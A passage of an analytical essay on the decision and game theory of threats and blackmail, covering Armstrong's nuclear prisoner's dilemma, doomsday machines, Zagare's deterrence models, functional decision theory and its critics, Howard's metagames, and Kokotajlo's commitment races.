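Only Gauthier's 1984 theory supports using the bomb, and he later abandoned it. Lewis and Parfit have the stronger argument about the act itself. Once the countess has refused, the baron has already gained or lost any benefits of having been dangerous, and setting off the bomb adds nothing to them. But the countess needs to know whether he would punish her, not whether it would be rational, and what he would do depends on what kind of player he is.

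### A machine that punishes

The strategist Herman Kahn described a doomsday machine in 1960. At the signal of an impending nuclear attack, a computer connected to a stockpile of hydrogen bombs would detonate them all and cover the planet in fallout. It would act without human help and despite any attempt to stop it. The Soviet Union later built a system known as Dead Hand, or Perimeter, which some writers have called a doomsday machine.

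The objection that a rational threatener will choose not to punish does not apply to a machine that nobody can stop, because nobody has a choice to make after the refusal. The owner's only decision is whether to switch the machine on, and Gauthier's 1984 calculation is the right one for that decision. If the machine gives the baron 5 when it works and −100 when it goes off, he should switch it on only if the total chance of an explosion, from false alarms as well as refusals, is below 4/105. Brams and Kilgour make a similar point in *Optimal Deterrence*, where they say that Gauthier's reasoning makes sense only if prior commitments guarantee retaliation.

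Kahn accepted that planners might find the machine attractive because its threat was so credible, but he didn't recommend that the United States acquire one. Among other things, he worried that another nuclear-armed country might set it off. The objection also returns if the owner can still switch the machine off, because a countess who can inspect it will find the switch and expect him to use it.

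Armstrong's program for the baron works much like such a machine, because it has no step for reconsidering. The countess can see this in the code, so she expects the punishment. Writing or running the program may have been rational if the risk was low enough, even though the punishment itself would be pointless.

### A player that judges policies

A different sort of baron does decide what to do after a refusal, by asking which policy would have been best to have from the start. He uses the bomb because nuclear blackmail scored higher than any other policy, even though defecting would now leave him better off.

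The objection assumes that a rational player always takes the best action still available, and this baron doesn't. A countess who models him correctly will expect the bomb. His way of deciding also has a benefit that comparing actions leaves out, because her prediction of what he would do if she defected determines what she actually does. A baron who would always relent encourages her to defect. Gauthier used similar reasoning when he argued that a way of deliberating should get credit for the actions it makes possible as well as for those it selects.

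That advantage exists only before she moves. If the baron had allowed for a 2% risk of refusal, a refusal would be an outcome he had foreseen and accepted, and under the 1984 theory he would have no excuse for relenting. But Armstrong's baron chose his policy because his simulation showed that she would give in. A refusal would prove the simulation wrong, and Gauthier always allowed people to reconsider when circumstances turned out to be quite different from those they had planned for. If the countess knew that he would reconsider for this reason, she could refuse safely. His threat is therefore credible only if his policy is to punish her even when her refusal shows that he chose the policy by mistake.

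Such a player is possible, because someone could write the program. It is harder to show that every rational player would be like this. Players who judge policies get better results when others can read them, which is a reason to be that sort of player. But Parfit distinguishes having a disposition from acting on it, and a reason to have the disposition may not be a reason to carry out the threat. A baron who sets off the bomb for the sake of a policy that has already failed looks a lot like the islander who dies for a coconut.

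### A player who could still stop

The objection succeeds against a baron who can still change his mind and who judges each action by its consequences. He will relent, and because the countess knows this, his threat is empty. Lewis lists several ways to deter someone without really intending to retaliate: pretending to intend it, making retaliation automatic, making the other side fear an uncontrolled rage, or leaving it uncertain what will happen. Pretending doesn't work against a target who can run the threatener's program, and if retaliation is automatic, he no longer chooses whether to retaliate. If he acted in a rage, he would no longer be judging by consequences. That leaves uncertainty, which can deter only if the target can't work out exactly what he will do.

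Governments with nuclear weapons are mostly in this position, since people have to decide whether to launch them. The political scientist Frank Zagare argues that the classical theory of nuclear deterrence never dealt with the problem. In *Double deterrence*, Zagare (2023) says the theory assumes that states are rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. He quotes Bernard Brodie, one of the theory's founders, who wrote in 1959 that for deterrence to work, an enemy must expect its victim to be "vindictive and irrational". Schelling also thought that seeming fully rational and in control of itself did not always help a country.

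Zagare makes the charge more precise in a chapter on what he calls perfect deterrence theory. Classical theorists often modelled the Cold War as Chicken, with attacking in place of driving straight. Both sides rank war last, so war can't be a Nash equilibrium. But peace isn't an equilibrium either, because each side would do better by attacking an opponent that holds back. To explain why neither attacked, classical theorists have to assume both that each side would answer an attack by starting a war it ranks below giving way, and that each side holds back because it is too sensible to risk such a war.

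This is a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to follow from rational choice alone. Armstrong's game avoids outright contradiction because only the baron thinks in terms of policies. Somebody could write two programs that differ in this way, but if the game is meant to describe rational players, it still needs a reason for the difference.

Zagare's alternative relies on subgame-perfect equilibrium. He calls a threat credible only if carrying it out would be rational, which is a narrower definition than the target having good reason to expect the threat to be carried out. In his models, deterrence can work even without a threat that is credible in this sense. In one model, a challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender concedes or resists, and if the defender resists, the challenger backs down or fights. The payoffs are ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

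| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No demand | 3 | 4 |
| Defender concedes | 4 | 2 |
| Challenger backs down | 2 | 3 |
| War | 1 | 1 |

If the defender resisted, the challenger would back down, because backing down gives it a payoff of 2 and war gives it 1. The defender would therefore resist, so the challenger makes no demand. Deterrence works here even though war is the worst outcome for both sides, and it doesn't require anyone to be willing to start a war irrationally. If the challenger preferred war to backing down, it would fight, so the defender would concede and deterrence would fail. The result also depends on who moves last. The baron can't use this solution, because the last move in his game is his own decision to set off the bomb.

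Other threats are credible because the threatener would rather punish than put up with defiance. In an online discussion of decision theory, two people disagreed about one such proposal, in which a country with nuclear weapons, H, would threaten to bomb a country developing them, D, until D stopped. The critic said that H would lose if it had to bomb D, even though D would lose more, and that D could commit itself to continuing. The defender replied that the strategy assumed H considered the spread of nuclear weapons worse than the millions of deaths the bombing would cause. The defender said that H would then carry out the threat without any unusual decision theory, and that if the assumption was false, the threat was not credible and the strategy failed.

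The defender was right that whether it is rational for H to carry out the threat depends on how H ranks these outcomes. If H would rather bomb D than see it succeed, H is giving what Parfit calls a warning, and the objection about irrational punishment doesn't apply. H's preferences could still be indefensible, and the critic thought they were monstrous. The critic also pointed out that D might appear to give in while sharing its research with every other country, stirring up a revolt inside H or having H's leader assassinated. The defender agreed that these practical complications were by far the best arguments against such a strategy.

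Lewis thought that actual nuclear deterrence didn't involve the paradox either, for a different reason. After a large attack, a commander would know roughly where some of the bombs had exploded, but not how much of the country would survive, how many weapons the enemy had left or whether the war could still be stopped. A counterattack might save what remained, or it might achieve nothing but revenge. Because the commander could never be sure it was only revenge, launching a counterattack might be a reasonable gamble, though a terrible one. Lewis believed that an intention to retaliate only when it might do some good was frightening enough to deter anybody. He thought the far smaller American arsenal of 35 years earlier had been enough to deter Stalin.

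If Lewis was right, a government doesn't need to intend pointless revenge, and intending it would be wrong because it is needlessly dangerous. His argument depends on how little anyone would know during a nuclear war. But the baron knows his payoffs exactly, and there is no chance that the bomb will save anything.

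## Should the target give in?

A countess who expects the baron to relent can safely defect. If his program has no step for relenting, she should cooperate, according to Armstrong's calculation. Yudkowsky thinks she should have been a different kind of player from the start.

### The argument from the rock

His argument, which *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* quotes at length, begins with the standard that a rational player should do at least as well for itself as a rock would. Behaving like a rock takes no intelligence and almost no effort, so a player whose intelligence leaves it worse off than a rock should behave like one instead. In the nuclear prisoner's dilemma, the rock is a refuser, a target that defects whatever the threatener has committed to.

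The baron has no reason to threaten a countess who would refuse, just as he had no reason to blackmail one who would never pay. If his simulation shows that she will defect despite a threat, he defects without making one, and she gets 1 instead of the 0 she would get by yielding.

Yudkowsky would build players that can respond to offers that help both sides but can't respond to threats. He doesn't want them to be as unresponsive as a rock, because two programs that can read each other benefit from being able to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The baron's best policy towards such a target is copycat. The target then cooperates, and each gets 3.

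The table gives the target's payoff against two kinds of threatener.

| Target | Threatener who threatens only where it works | Threatener who punishes refusal too |
|---|---|---|
| Yields to threats | 0 | 0 |
| Refuser | 1 | −100 |
| Selective target | 3 | −100 |

Armstrong's baron threatens only targets who will give in. A commenter on the post recommended a similar strategy called "Prudent Extorter". A prudent extorter extorts the vulnerable, cooperates with anyone else who will cooperate back, and defects against the rest. Two prudent extorters cooperate with each other, and neither carries out threats against something that cannot give in, such as a rock. If all threateners were like this, a target would lose nothing by refusing, and Yudkowsky would plainly be right.

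### Bombing the occasional rock

The post's author imagines a threatener with a good reason to bomb a target who refuses. If he spared the target, his other victims would see that being a rock works and would become rocks too, so he bombs one now and then to keep the rest obedient. The author adds that this threatener has in effect become a rock himself. The target is now playing Chicken against somebody who never swerves, so the sensible response is to give in.

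Yudkowsky's standard doesn't settle whether the target should give in. It requires a player to do no worse than a rock, but here the rock gets −100 and the player who yields gets 0. His exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular decision algorithms doesn't apply, because this threatener punishes everyone who defects, whatever algorithm they used.

Can the threatener afford it? Suppose that a share q of his targets are refusers and that he bombs every one of them. His threat earns him, on average,

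5(1 − q) − 100q = 5 − 105q.

If he adopted copycat instead, he would get 3 from each of the others and 1 from each refuser, or 3 − 2q on average. The threat is better only if q is below 2/103, about 1.9%. With just one refuser among 51 targets, copycat earns more in total, 151 to 150. The limit is lower than Gauthier's 3.8% because the baron's alternative in that calculation was mutual defection, which is worth less to him than mutual cooperation.

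So the threatener needs almost everyone to obey. He also has to survive his own bomb, and his other victims have to hear about it. In Armstrong's story the bomb would kill the baron, so he would have no other victims to keep obedient. The reply works better when the punishment is ruinous but not fatal, or when many copies of one program follow the same policy.

Refusers may still have trouble reaching the 1.9%. Suppose that ten targets in a thousand refuse. The threatener earns 3.95 per target from threats and would earn 2.98 from copying, so he keeps making threats, and each of the ten gets −100. An eleventh refuser would also get −100 without changing his policy. He stops only if at least twenty refuse, so she has no selfish reason to refuse unless nine others join her.

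Another commenter on the post separated threateners by how they came to make threats. Some became extortionists because they predicted that the target would yield, and would have cooperated if they had predicted refusal. Others are extortionists by nature, through some quirk of evolution or learning, and would threaten the target regardless. If x is the share of natural extortionists, then with the payoffs used here a selective target averages 3(1 − x) − 100x, while one who yields gets 0 from everybody. Refusing is therefore better if x is below 3/103, about 2.9%. With the commenter's own payoffs, the limit is 4/55, about 7.3%, and the commenter expected natural extortionists to be rarer than that.

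A third participant asked whether the second group was so small. A threatener may have calculated carefully that nearly everyone yields and that the occasional refuser is worth the risk. If he never considered how this target decides, her refusal deters him no more than it would deter a natural extortionist. This is the most serious difficulty for the rock argument, because such a threatener needs only a rough idea of the population and no simulation.

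### The letter from the blackmailer

Yudkowsky's advice to refuse is part of a general theory of choice, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares with two older theories. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory judges it by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had taken it. A functional decision theorist imagines her decision procedure producing a different output, and also imagines the resulting changes in everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it.

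They explain the dependence with pocket calculators. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Anyone who imagines a different answer to the sum has to imagine both displays changing. An accurate prediction of a decision is related to the decision in the same way.

In their case of mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that would publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, she can't stop it herself. It stops only if the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. Since she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right. The victim receives a letter saying that the program is running.

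Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she can safely start the program. Both kinds of theorist would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

A functional decision theorist compares two possible outputs of her decision procedure. If it outputs "pay", the blackmailer will have predicted this and started the program, and she loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer will have predicted that and left her alone. She therefore refuses even if she has received the letter, though a perfect predictor would never send her one.

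Against an imperfect one, it sometimes does. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the functional decision theorist still refuses, and on the rare occasions when the letter arrives she loses the million. Above an error rate of 0.1% she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

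The same calculation applies to the countess. If the baron mistakes her for a yielding target with probability e, refusing is worth 3(1 − e) − 100e, which is positive when e is below 3/103, the same limit as for natural extortionists. Her decision depends only on how often she would face the threat even if she were known to refuse, whether the baron makes it by mistake, by nature or because he was thinking about the average target. A functional decision theorist is therefore not quite a rock, since she gives in when she would face such threats too often.

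She may also be able to solve the problem of the twenty refusers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe ten people who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. If they all know that the others are causal decision theorists like themselves, they stay home, because none of them expects the others to vote. Functional decision theorists vote, because each knows that the others are reasoning the same way and will reach the same answer. Twenty targets who all used functional decision theory could likewise refuse together. This depends on their reasoning really being alike, which is easier to arrange for copies of a program than for people.

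Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, reach the same verdict on blackmail by considering how an agent should be designed. Someone building an agent that might face this kind of blackmail would do better to build one that refuses. They conclude that a decision theory should choose among policies instead of actions, before taking account of what the agent has observed. In Armstrong's game, only the baron chooses this way. If the countess did too, her policy would include "if he has adopted nuclear blackmail, defect", and the baron would find this when he simulated her.

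Functional decision theory also recommends that the target keep some promises she could safely break. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. She leaves a causal decision theorist to die, because he wouldn't pay once safely in the city, but rescues a functional decision theorist, who would. The theory recommends paying the driver but refusing the blackmailer, because the driver helps people who would pay, while the blackmailer targets them.

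### Giving in most of the time

Refusing every threat harms the target if some threateners ignore its policy. A commenter on *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* pointed to a less harmful method, which Mikhail Samin had proposed. The target refuses just often enough to make the threat unprofitable and otherwise gives in, which avoids most of the harm.

Samin took the idea from Yudkowsky's treatment of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky's responder considers $5 fair but accepts an offer of $4 with a probability slightly below 5/6, rather than always rejecting it. The proposer keeps $6 if the offer is accepted, so he averages slightly less than $5 and would do better to offer an equal split. The responder still gets $4 most of the time.

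In the nuclear prisoner's dilemma, the natural baseline is the 3 that the baron would get from mutual cooperation. If the countess yields to his threat with probability p, he gets

5p − 100(1 − p) = 105p − 100,

which is below 3 as long as p is below 103/105, about 98.1%. She need refuse only about twice in 105 threats. In effect, each target acts as a refuser 1.9% of the time, so the whole population deters threats without anyone having to be a refuser all the time.

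When the threat comes anyway, Samin averages about −1.9, compared with −100 for a target who always refuses. Her policy beats always yielding as long as fewer than about 61% of threateners are extortionists by nature, whereas always refusing beats always yielding only if fewer than 2.9% are. On these figures, her policy is clearly better than always refusing.

However, the figures depend on three conditions. First, the countess has to know the baron's payoffs. If he lost only 10 from the bomb, she could yield no more than 13 times in 15, and if she still lost 100 from it, she would lose an average of 13 per threat. Samin advises a target who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs to refuse.

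The baron also has to intend to carry out his threat. If he would drop it after a refusal and go back to copying her, he loses nothing by trying it. He gets 5 when she yields and 3 when she doesn't, for an average of 4.96, so she should never yield to such a baron.

Finally, the baron must not be able to foresee her random choice. The simulator in the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues sees the result of the other player's coin toss. If the baron could do the same, he would threaten her only when she was about to yield, so her 1.9% would not deter him and she would have to refuse every time.

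### When the threat has already been made

Critics of functional decision theory mostly accept that it is useful to be known as someone who refuses, but they deny that refusing makes sense once the demand has arrived. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal, gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you if it came out, and a single payment of $1 would keep it quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and you are certain never to be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. A different sort of person might never have received the demand, but you have, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

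Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. The answer depends largely on how one measures success. Among people who have received a blackmailer's demand, those who pay do better, but people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer demands. Yudkowsky and Soares count those avoided demands when they measure success. Schwarz would rather compare how theories perform across a wide range of decision problems, however the problems arose, though he admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

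He also argues that people can resist blackmail without a new theory of choice. If a proud victim would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit, refusing is his best action by ordinary causal reasoning, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an advanced AI system could protect itself similarly by publicly changing its goals so that giving in to blackmail would be very bad for it. The countess would have to value defiance at more than 100 to prefer the bomb. She would then no longer have the payoffs in Armstrong's table, just as Kavka's threatener no longer has his original preferences after he corrupts himself.

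Defenders of the theory have replied that the person holding the letter may be a hypothetical victim whose reaction the blackmailer is considering, in which case refusing keeps the real victim safe. When a reader quoted this argument in the comments on Schwarz's post, Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

That answer is less secure if the threatener runs detailed simulations. Suppose the baron first tries his threat on one simulated countess, neither she nor the real countess can tell which she is, and both care only about what happens to the real one. If the countess deciding is simulated, refusing gets the real one 3 instead of 0. If she is real, she loses 100 by refusing. A causal decision theorist would therefore refuse only if she were at least 97% sure she was simulated. If she expects to yield, she thinks the chances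 are even, because the baron will threaten both countesses, and so she yields. If she expects to refuse, she can be almost certain she is simulated, because the baron hardly ever threatens a real countess who would refuse, and so she refuses. She does whichever she expects to do, so causal reasoning alone doesn't determine her choice.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a case with no simulation left to influence. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the person would take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because people who would take it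 save $100 and almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill objects that when you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the better one.

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on such theories, defended the recommendation in the comments. He would judge a policy across everything that could have happened, using the probabilities from before the person saw the bomb, so he thinks a decision problem should also specify how people come to face it. By that standard, taking the left-hand box is the better policy unless avoiding the fire is worth more than a trillion trillion times $100. This defense shows that the recommendation follows consistently from a clear standard, but it doesn't give the person looking at the bomb a reason to care about $100 saved in cases that did not occur.

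### A theory of choice or a commitment?

MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. Causal decision theory is a standard for judging acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure would serve an agent best, and then judge acts by whether they conform to it. MacAskill would apply causal decision theory to acts and dispositions separately, so it can be right to pay a blackmailer and also right to be someone who would refuse. This is close to Parfit's view of threat-ignorers, but MacAskill dislikes the label "rational irrationality" because only the act of refusing is irrational, not the disposition to refuse.

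In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied (2026) went further and suggested presenting refusal as the result of a general commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. Decision theory could then keep its usual verdict that refusing is irrational, and a separate theory would study which commitments to make. Schmied offered this mainly to make the advice easier to accept, and he himself thinks refusing is the correct act.

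Wei Dai, who proposed an early version of policy-based decision theory in 2009, objected to giving up the word "rational". He didn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational before anyone had ruled out a better account of rationality, on which people should do what is rational at all times. Another reader asked what someone who had made the commitment should do if they then faced the bomb, and thought they should obviously abandon it. But a predictor could foresee that, so the commitment would lose its benefits.

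Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an action, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Explicit commitments take foresight and can be expensive, and a functional decision theorist doesn't need them. But Kavka, Lewis and Parfit rejected the same premise for the threatener, so anyone who accepts it for the target needs a reason not to accept it for the threatener too.

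Their other main argument is that functional decision theory performs best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem itself. They acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness, and MacAskill considers the argument weak without one. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that critics of the idea of fair problems would never hold any other way of making decisions to the same standard. Even if that is true, fairness doesn't settle whether to yield. The countess's problem seems fair, because a baron who bombs every defector responds only to behaviour, but yielding gets her more than refusing if he would have threatened her anyway.

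Whether the target relies on a commitment or on a decision theory matters in practice when the prediction was made before the commitment. Suppose the baron copied the countess's program yesterday and will use the copy to decide whether to threaten her. If she is a causal decision theorist, she has good reason today to commit to refusing threats from future predictors. But she has no reason to make that commitment against the baron, because nothing she does now can change yesterday's copy. A functional decision theorist refuses in both cases, because she treats the copy's answer and her own as the output of one procedure. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has been predicting them accurately enough, but it could matter a great deal for programs whose source code others can read.

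The critics have the better argument about the act itself in the cases they describe, where the threat is certain and no other prediction depends on the response. But a threatener needs to know whether the target will pay, and a target who has firmly resolved to refuse is equally unprofitable whether or not philosophers call her rational. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* similarly describes the puzzles with predictors as a new form of the old debate about paying blackmailers. Once a predictor has to work out what somebody would do in a situation that may never arise, the problem belongs as much to game theory as to decision theory.

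### Telling a threat from a boulder

Refusing to give in protects a target only if the harm depends on how she would respond. A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her car should swerve, since a driver who never swerved would meet just as many boulders and fare much worse. Functional decision theory also recommends swerving.

This gives threateners a reason to look like boulders. The baron could delete the part of his program that takes account of the countess's policy, or send a messenger who has no authority to negotiate. Defenders of refusal answer that the countess should ask why the boulder is there. If somebody pushed it because they expected drivers to swerve, she should respond to that person as she would to any other threatener. This is sound advice if she can find out. If she can't, she has to estimate the probability that the danger would have come whatever her policy was,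 and compare it with the 2.9% limit, or with 61% if she can use Samin's method.

Some demands only resemble blackmail. In another case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a woman has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor known to be honest writes to ask her for $1,000. The letter explains that he knows whether the rumour is true and would write only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would mean that the house is sound. Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse, because the money has no effect on termites. The causal decision theorist does pay in mechanical blackmail, because there the payment prevents the harm.

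Everyday bargaining can be harder to classify. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* compares an opponent who will settle for nothing less than $80, one who reasonably asks for $50, and a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95. All three withhold something the other person wants unless they are paid. A customer who refuses to pay the barista is no worse off than if the café had been closed, whereas the baron makes the countess worse off than if he had never approached her.

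Parfit's distinction between threats and warnings helps with some of the other cases. A landlord would usually rather have a tenant who pays rent, so evicting one who doesn't is in his interest whatever the tenant's policy is. Refusing to respond to this "threat" would only leave the tenant homeless. Criminal punishment fits the distinction less neatly. Imprisoning a thief may cost the state more than it gains from that thief, but the state imprisons him partly to deter others, just as the threatener in the 2025 post occasionally bombs a rock. A lone thief who resolves to ignore the law doesn't remove that reason, so the state will still imprison him.

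MacAskill doubts that a sharp line exists. He imagines a physical process that becomes, step by step, more complicated and more like an agent making predictions. At some step functional decision theory has to change its advice, although almost nothing about the process has changed. A similar series could run from a boulder to a blackmailer. The countess can avoid part of this difficulty by working with probabilities. Refusing and yielding are worth the same to her at the 2.9% limit, so it hardly matters which side of the limit she puts a borderline case on. But to estimate the probability, she needs to know what it takes for someone else's behaviour to depend on her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependencies from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

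## What happens when both players commit?

Armstrong lets only the baron choose a policy. Suppose the countess also adopts his policy of nuclear blackmail, so each player defects if the other cooperates and nukes otherwise. A pair of actions can be the outcome only if each player's action follows their policy, given the other's action. The table covers all nine pairs, since three of its rows can occur in either order.

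| Actions | What the two policies prescribe in response | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Both defect | No |
| One cooperates, one defects | The cooperator nukes, the defector defects | No |
| One cooperates, one nukes | The cooperator nukes, the nuker defects | No |
| Both defect | Both nuke | No |
| One defects, one nukes | Both nuke | No |
| Both nuke | Both nuke | Yes |

Mutual destruction is the only outcome that fits both policies. The same thing happens if the countess copies the baron's every move. Their actions must then match, but he defects if she cooperates and nukes if she defects, so their actions can match only if both nuke.

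Letting the programs sometimes act without simulating their opponent hardly changes the result. Two copies of the baron's threat program avoid the bomb only if both skip the simulation. If each skips it with probability ε = 1%, they destroy each other 9,999 times in 10,000. When the threat program plays Oesterheld's copying program, the figure is about 9,994.

The countess, like the baron, has 27 possible policies. He can get his 5 only if her policy is to cooperate when he defects. Nine policies meet this condition, and choosing one amounts to giving in. Another 12, including the refuser's, lead to the bomb. The other six have no consistent outcome. For example, she might copy him when he cooperates or defects but cooperate if he nukes. Whatever the two of them do, at least one is then departing from their policy. The baron's conditional threat therefore succeeds only against a player who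 doesn't respond with a condition of her own.

### Policies that respond to policies

Armstrong's archduke, the countess's brother, avoids this problem by responding to the baron's policy instead of his action. He can't rely on whether the baron reveals the affair, because a successful blackmailer also stays silent. The archduke will shoot the baron for adopting blackmail or blabbermouth, and leave him alone for adopting anti-blackmail or not-a-word. Blackmail would earn the baron 10, so if being shot would lower his payoff by more than that, he does better to choose one of the permitted policies and get 0.

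Each level has many more options than the one below. The countess has two actions, the baron has four policies for responding to them, and the archduke has 2⁴ = 16 policies for responding to the baron's. Someone threatening the archduke in the same way would have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 policies.

Nigel Howard called such levels metagames, and the political scientist Michael Taylor works through Howard's theory for the prisoner's dilemma in *The Possibility of Cooperation*. At the first level, player 1 chooses an action and player 2 chooses one of the four policies that Armstrong later gave the baron. The only equilibrium is still mutual defection. If player 1 cooperated and player 2 copied, player 2 could get 5 instead of 3 by switching to defection, because player 1's action is held fixed when testing for an equilibrium. Armstrong's baron chooses to copy because he expects the countess's action to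 change with his policy.

At the second level, player 1 chooses a rule that gives an action for each of player 2's four policies. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, in which player 2 copies player 1's action, and player 1 cooperates with a copier but defects against the other three policies. If player 2 switched to defecting, player 1 would defect as well, and player 2's payoff would fall from 3 to 1. Armstrong's countess responds to the baron in the same way as player 1. Taylor notes that a second rule also supports cooperation, but that players in this metagame should expect the first, because it never does worse and sometimes does better.

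The same test leads to cooperation in the ordinary dilemma, but it favours the threatener once the players have bombs. No rule ever does better for the countess than making the best reply to every policy, and the best reply to nuclear blackmail is to give in. The baron therefore adopts nuclear blackmail and gets 5. In another equilibrium, the countess cooperates only with a copier and defects otherwise, so the baron copies and both get 3. But her rule does worse than the best reply if the baron adopts nuclear blackmail anyway.

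Adding further levels doesn't help, since Howard proved that they produce no new equilibrium outcomes with two players. Taylor rejects the theory as an explanation of behavior in a single prisoner's dilemma, where each player has to choose without seeing the other's action. If both players were on the same level, even a referee who enforced their policies could not always determine an outcome. For example, if each cooperates only when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their policies. The theory works because one player is a level above the other, which Taylor takes to mean that one of them really moves second. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, called his solution descriptive, not normative, so it gives neither player a reason to accept the lower level.

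Programs that read each other can respond to each other's policies, which answers part of Taylor's objection, but they still need some way to decide who responds to whom. Armstrong claims that two players can't both hold a superior epistemic vantage, but this doesn't determine which of them will hold it or stop both from trying. In Armstrong's example, the baron vows to reveal the affair if the countess doesn't pay or tries to stop him, while she vows never to pay if he blackmails her. If both keep their word, he reveals the affair and each gets −100.

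A commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* thought that whoever commits first wins. Once the baron has committed, the countess gains nothing by committing to refuse, so she has to commit and tell him so before he makes his threat. Another commenter objected that there is no "first", because a program's source code already fixes what it will do. A third replied that the outcome depends on which player learns of the other's commitment while still free to respond to it.

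### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019) developed this last idea in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how the available options came about. Such an agent is both a bully and a coward, because it threatens anyone who seems likely to give in, and gives in to any credible threat it knows about unless its reputation is at stake. If two of these agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins.

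An agent commits "first" here if it does so before finding out what the other has done, regardless of clock time. It gains by doing this because each agent gradually learns about the other, by simulation or otherwise, and at any point yields to the commitments it has learned about so far.

Suppose the countess can bind herself to cooperate only with a copier and to defect otherwise. If she does this before looking at the baron's program, and he then simulates her, he will copy her and both will get 3. If she looks first and finds that he has already adopted nuclear blackmail, her best reply is to cooperate, which gives her 0 and leaves her 3 worse off than if she had committed without looking. But the baron has the same reason to bind himself before looking at her, and if both do so, she defects and he nukes her.

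The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, models the decision whether to make such threats as a game of Chicken. Suppose each player in the nuclear prisoner's dilemma either commits to nuclear blackmail without first looking at the other's strategy or waits and makes the best reply. If only one commits, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both commit, each gets −100, and if neither does, both defect and get 1. When they can't coordinate, in equilibrium each commits with probability 1/26. They then destroy each other in one game out of 676 on average, and each player's average payoff is about 0.96, slightly less than the 1 they would get if neither could commit.

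Thinking longer can hurt in the same way as looking, because an agent that works out what others are likely to have committed to may give in to them. Kokotajlo worries that agents will therefore commit before they understand enough to choose well. In his example, two advanced AI systems each resolve early to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different standard for a fair division. When they meet many years later, each considers the other a bully, and they end up at war even though neither wanted to exploit anyone.

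Yudkowsky replied that such races occur only between agents that behave foolishly when faced with an apparently committed opponent. He would accept an unfair demand just rarely enough to make it unprofitable, as his responder does in the ultimatum game, and no opponent could avoid this by committing earlier. The reply assumes that the opponent cares whether the demand is profitable. Another participant pointed out that the opponent can use the same method in reverse, by checking what Yudkowsky's policy counts as fair and punishing him for any difference from its own standard. That would give him a reason to adopt the opponent's standard. Each would then be trying to shape the other's incentives without giving way.

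Wei Dai said he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that he did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve. His method defends well against a threatener who is still calculating, but it can't undo a commitment that someone has already made.

Others suggested that a player refuse to look at what the other commits to. A driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold can't see the other driver throw out the steering wheel, so throwing it out achieves nothing. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is itself a kind of commitment, to act on whatever one already believes, and that two blindfolded drivers who each expect the other to swerve will crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on a similar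 idea, that an agent need only avoid simulating the other until it has committed itself. It now acknowledges a potentially fatal flaw in its proposal and offers only the hope of keeping a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

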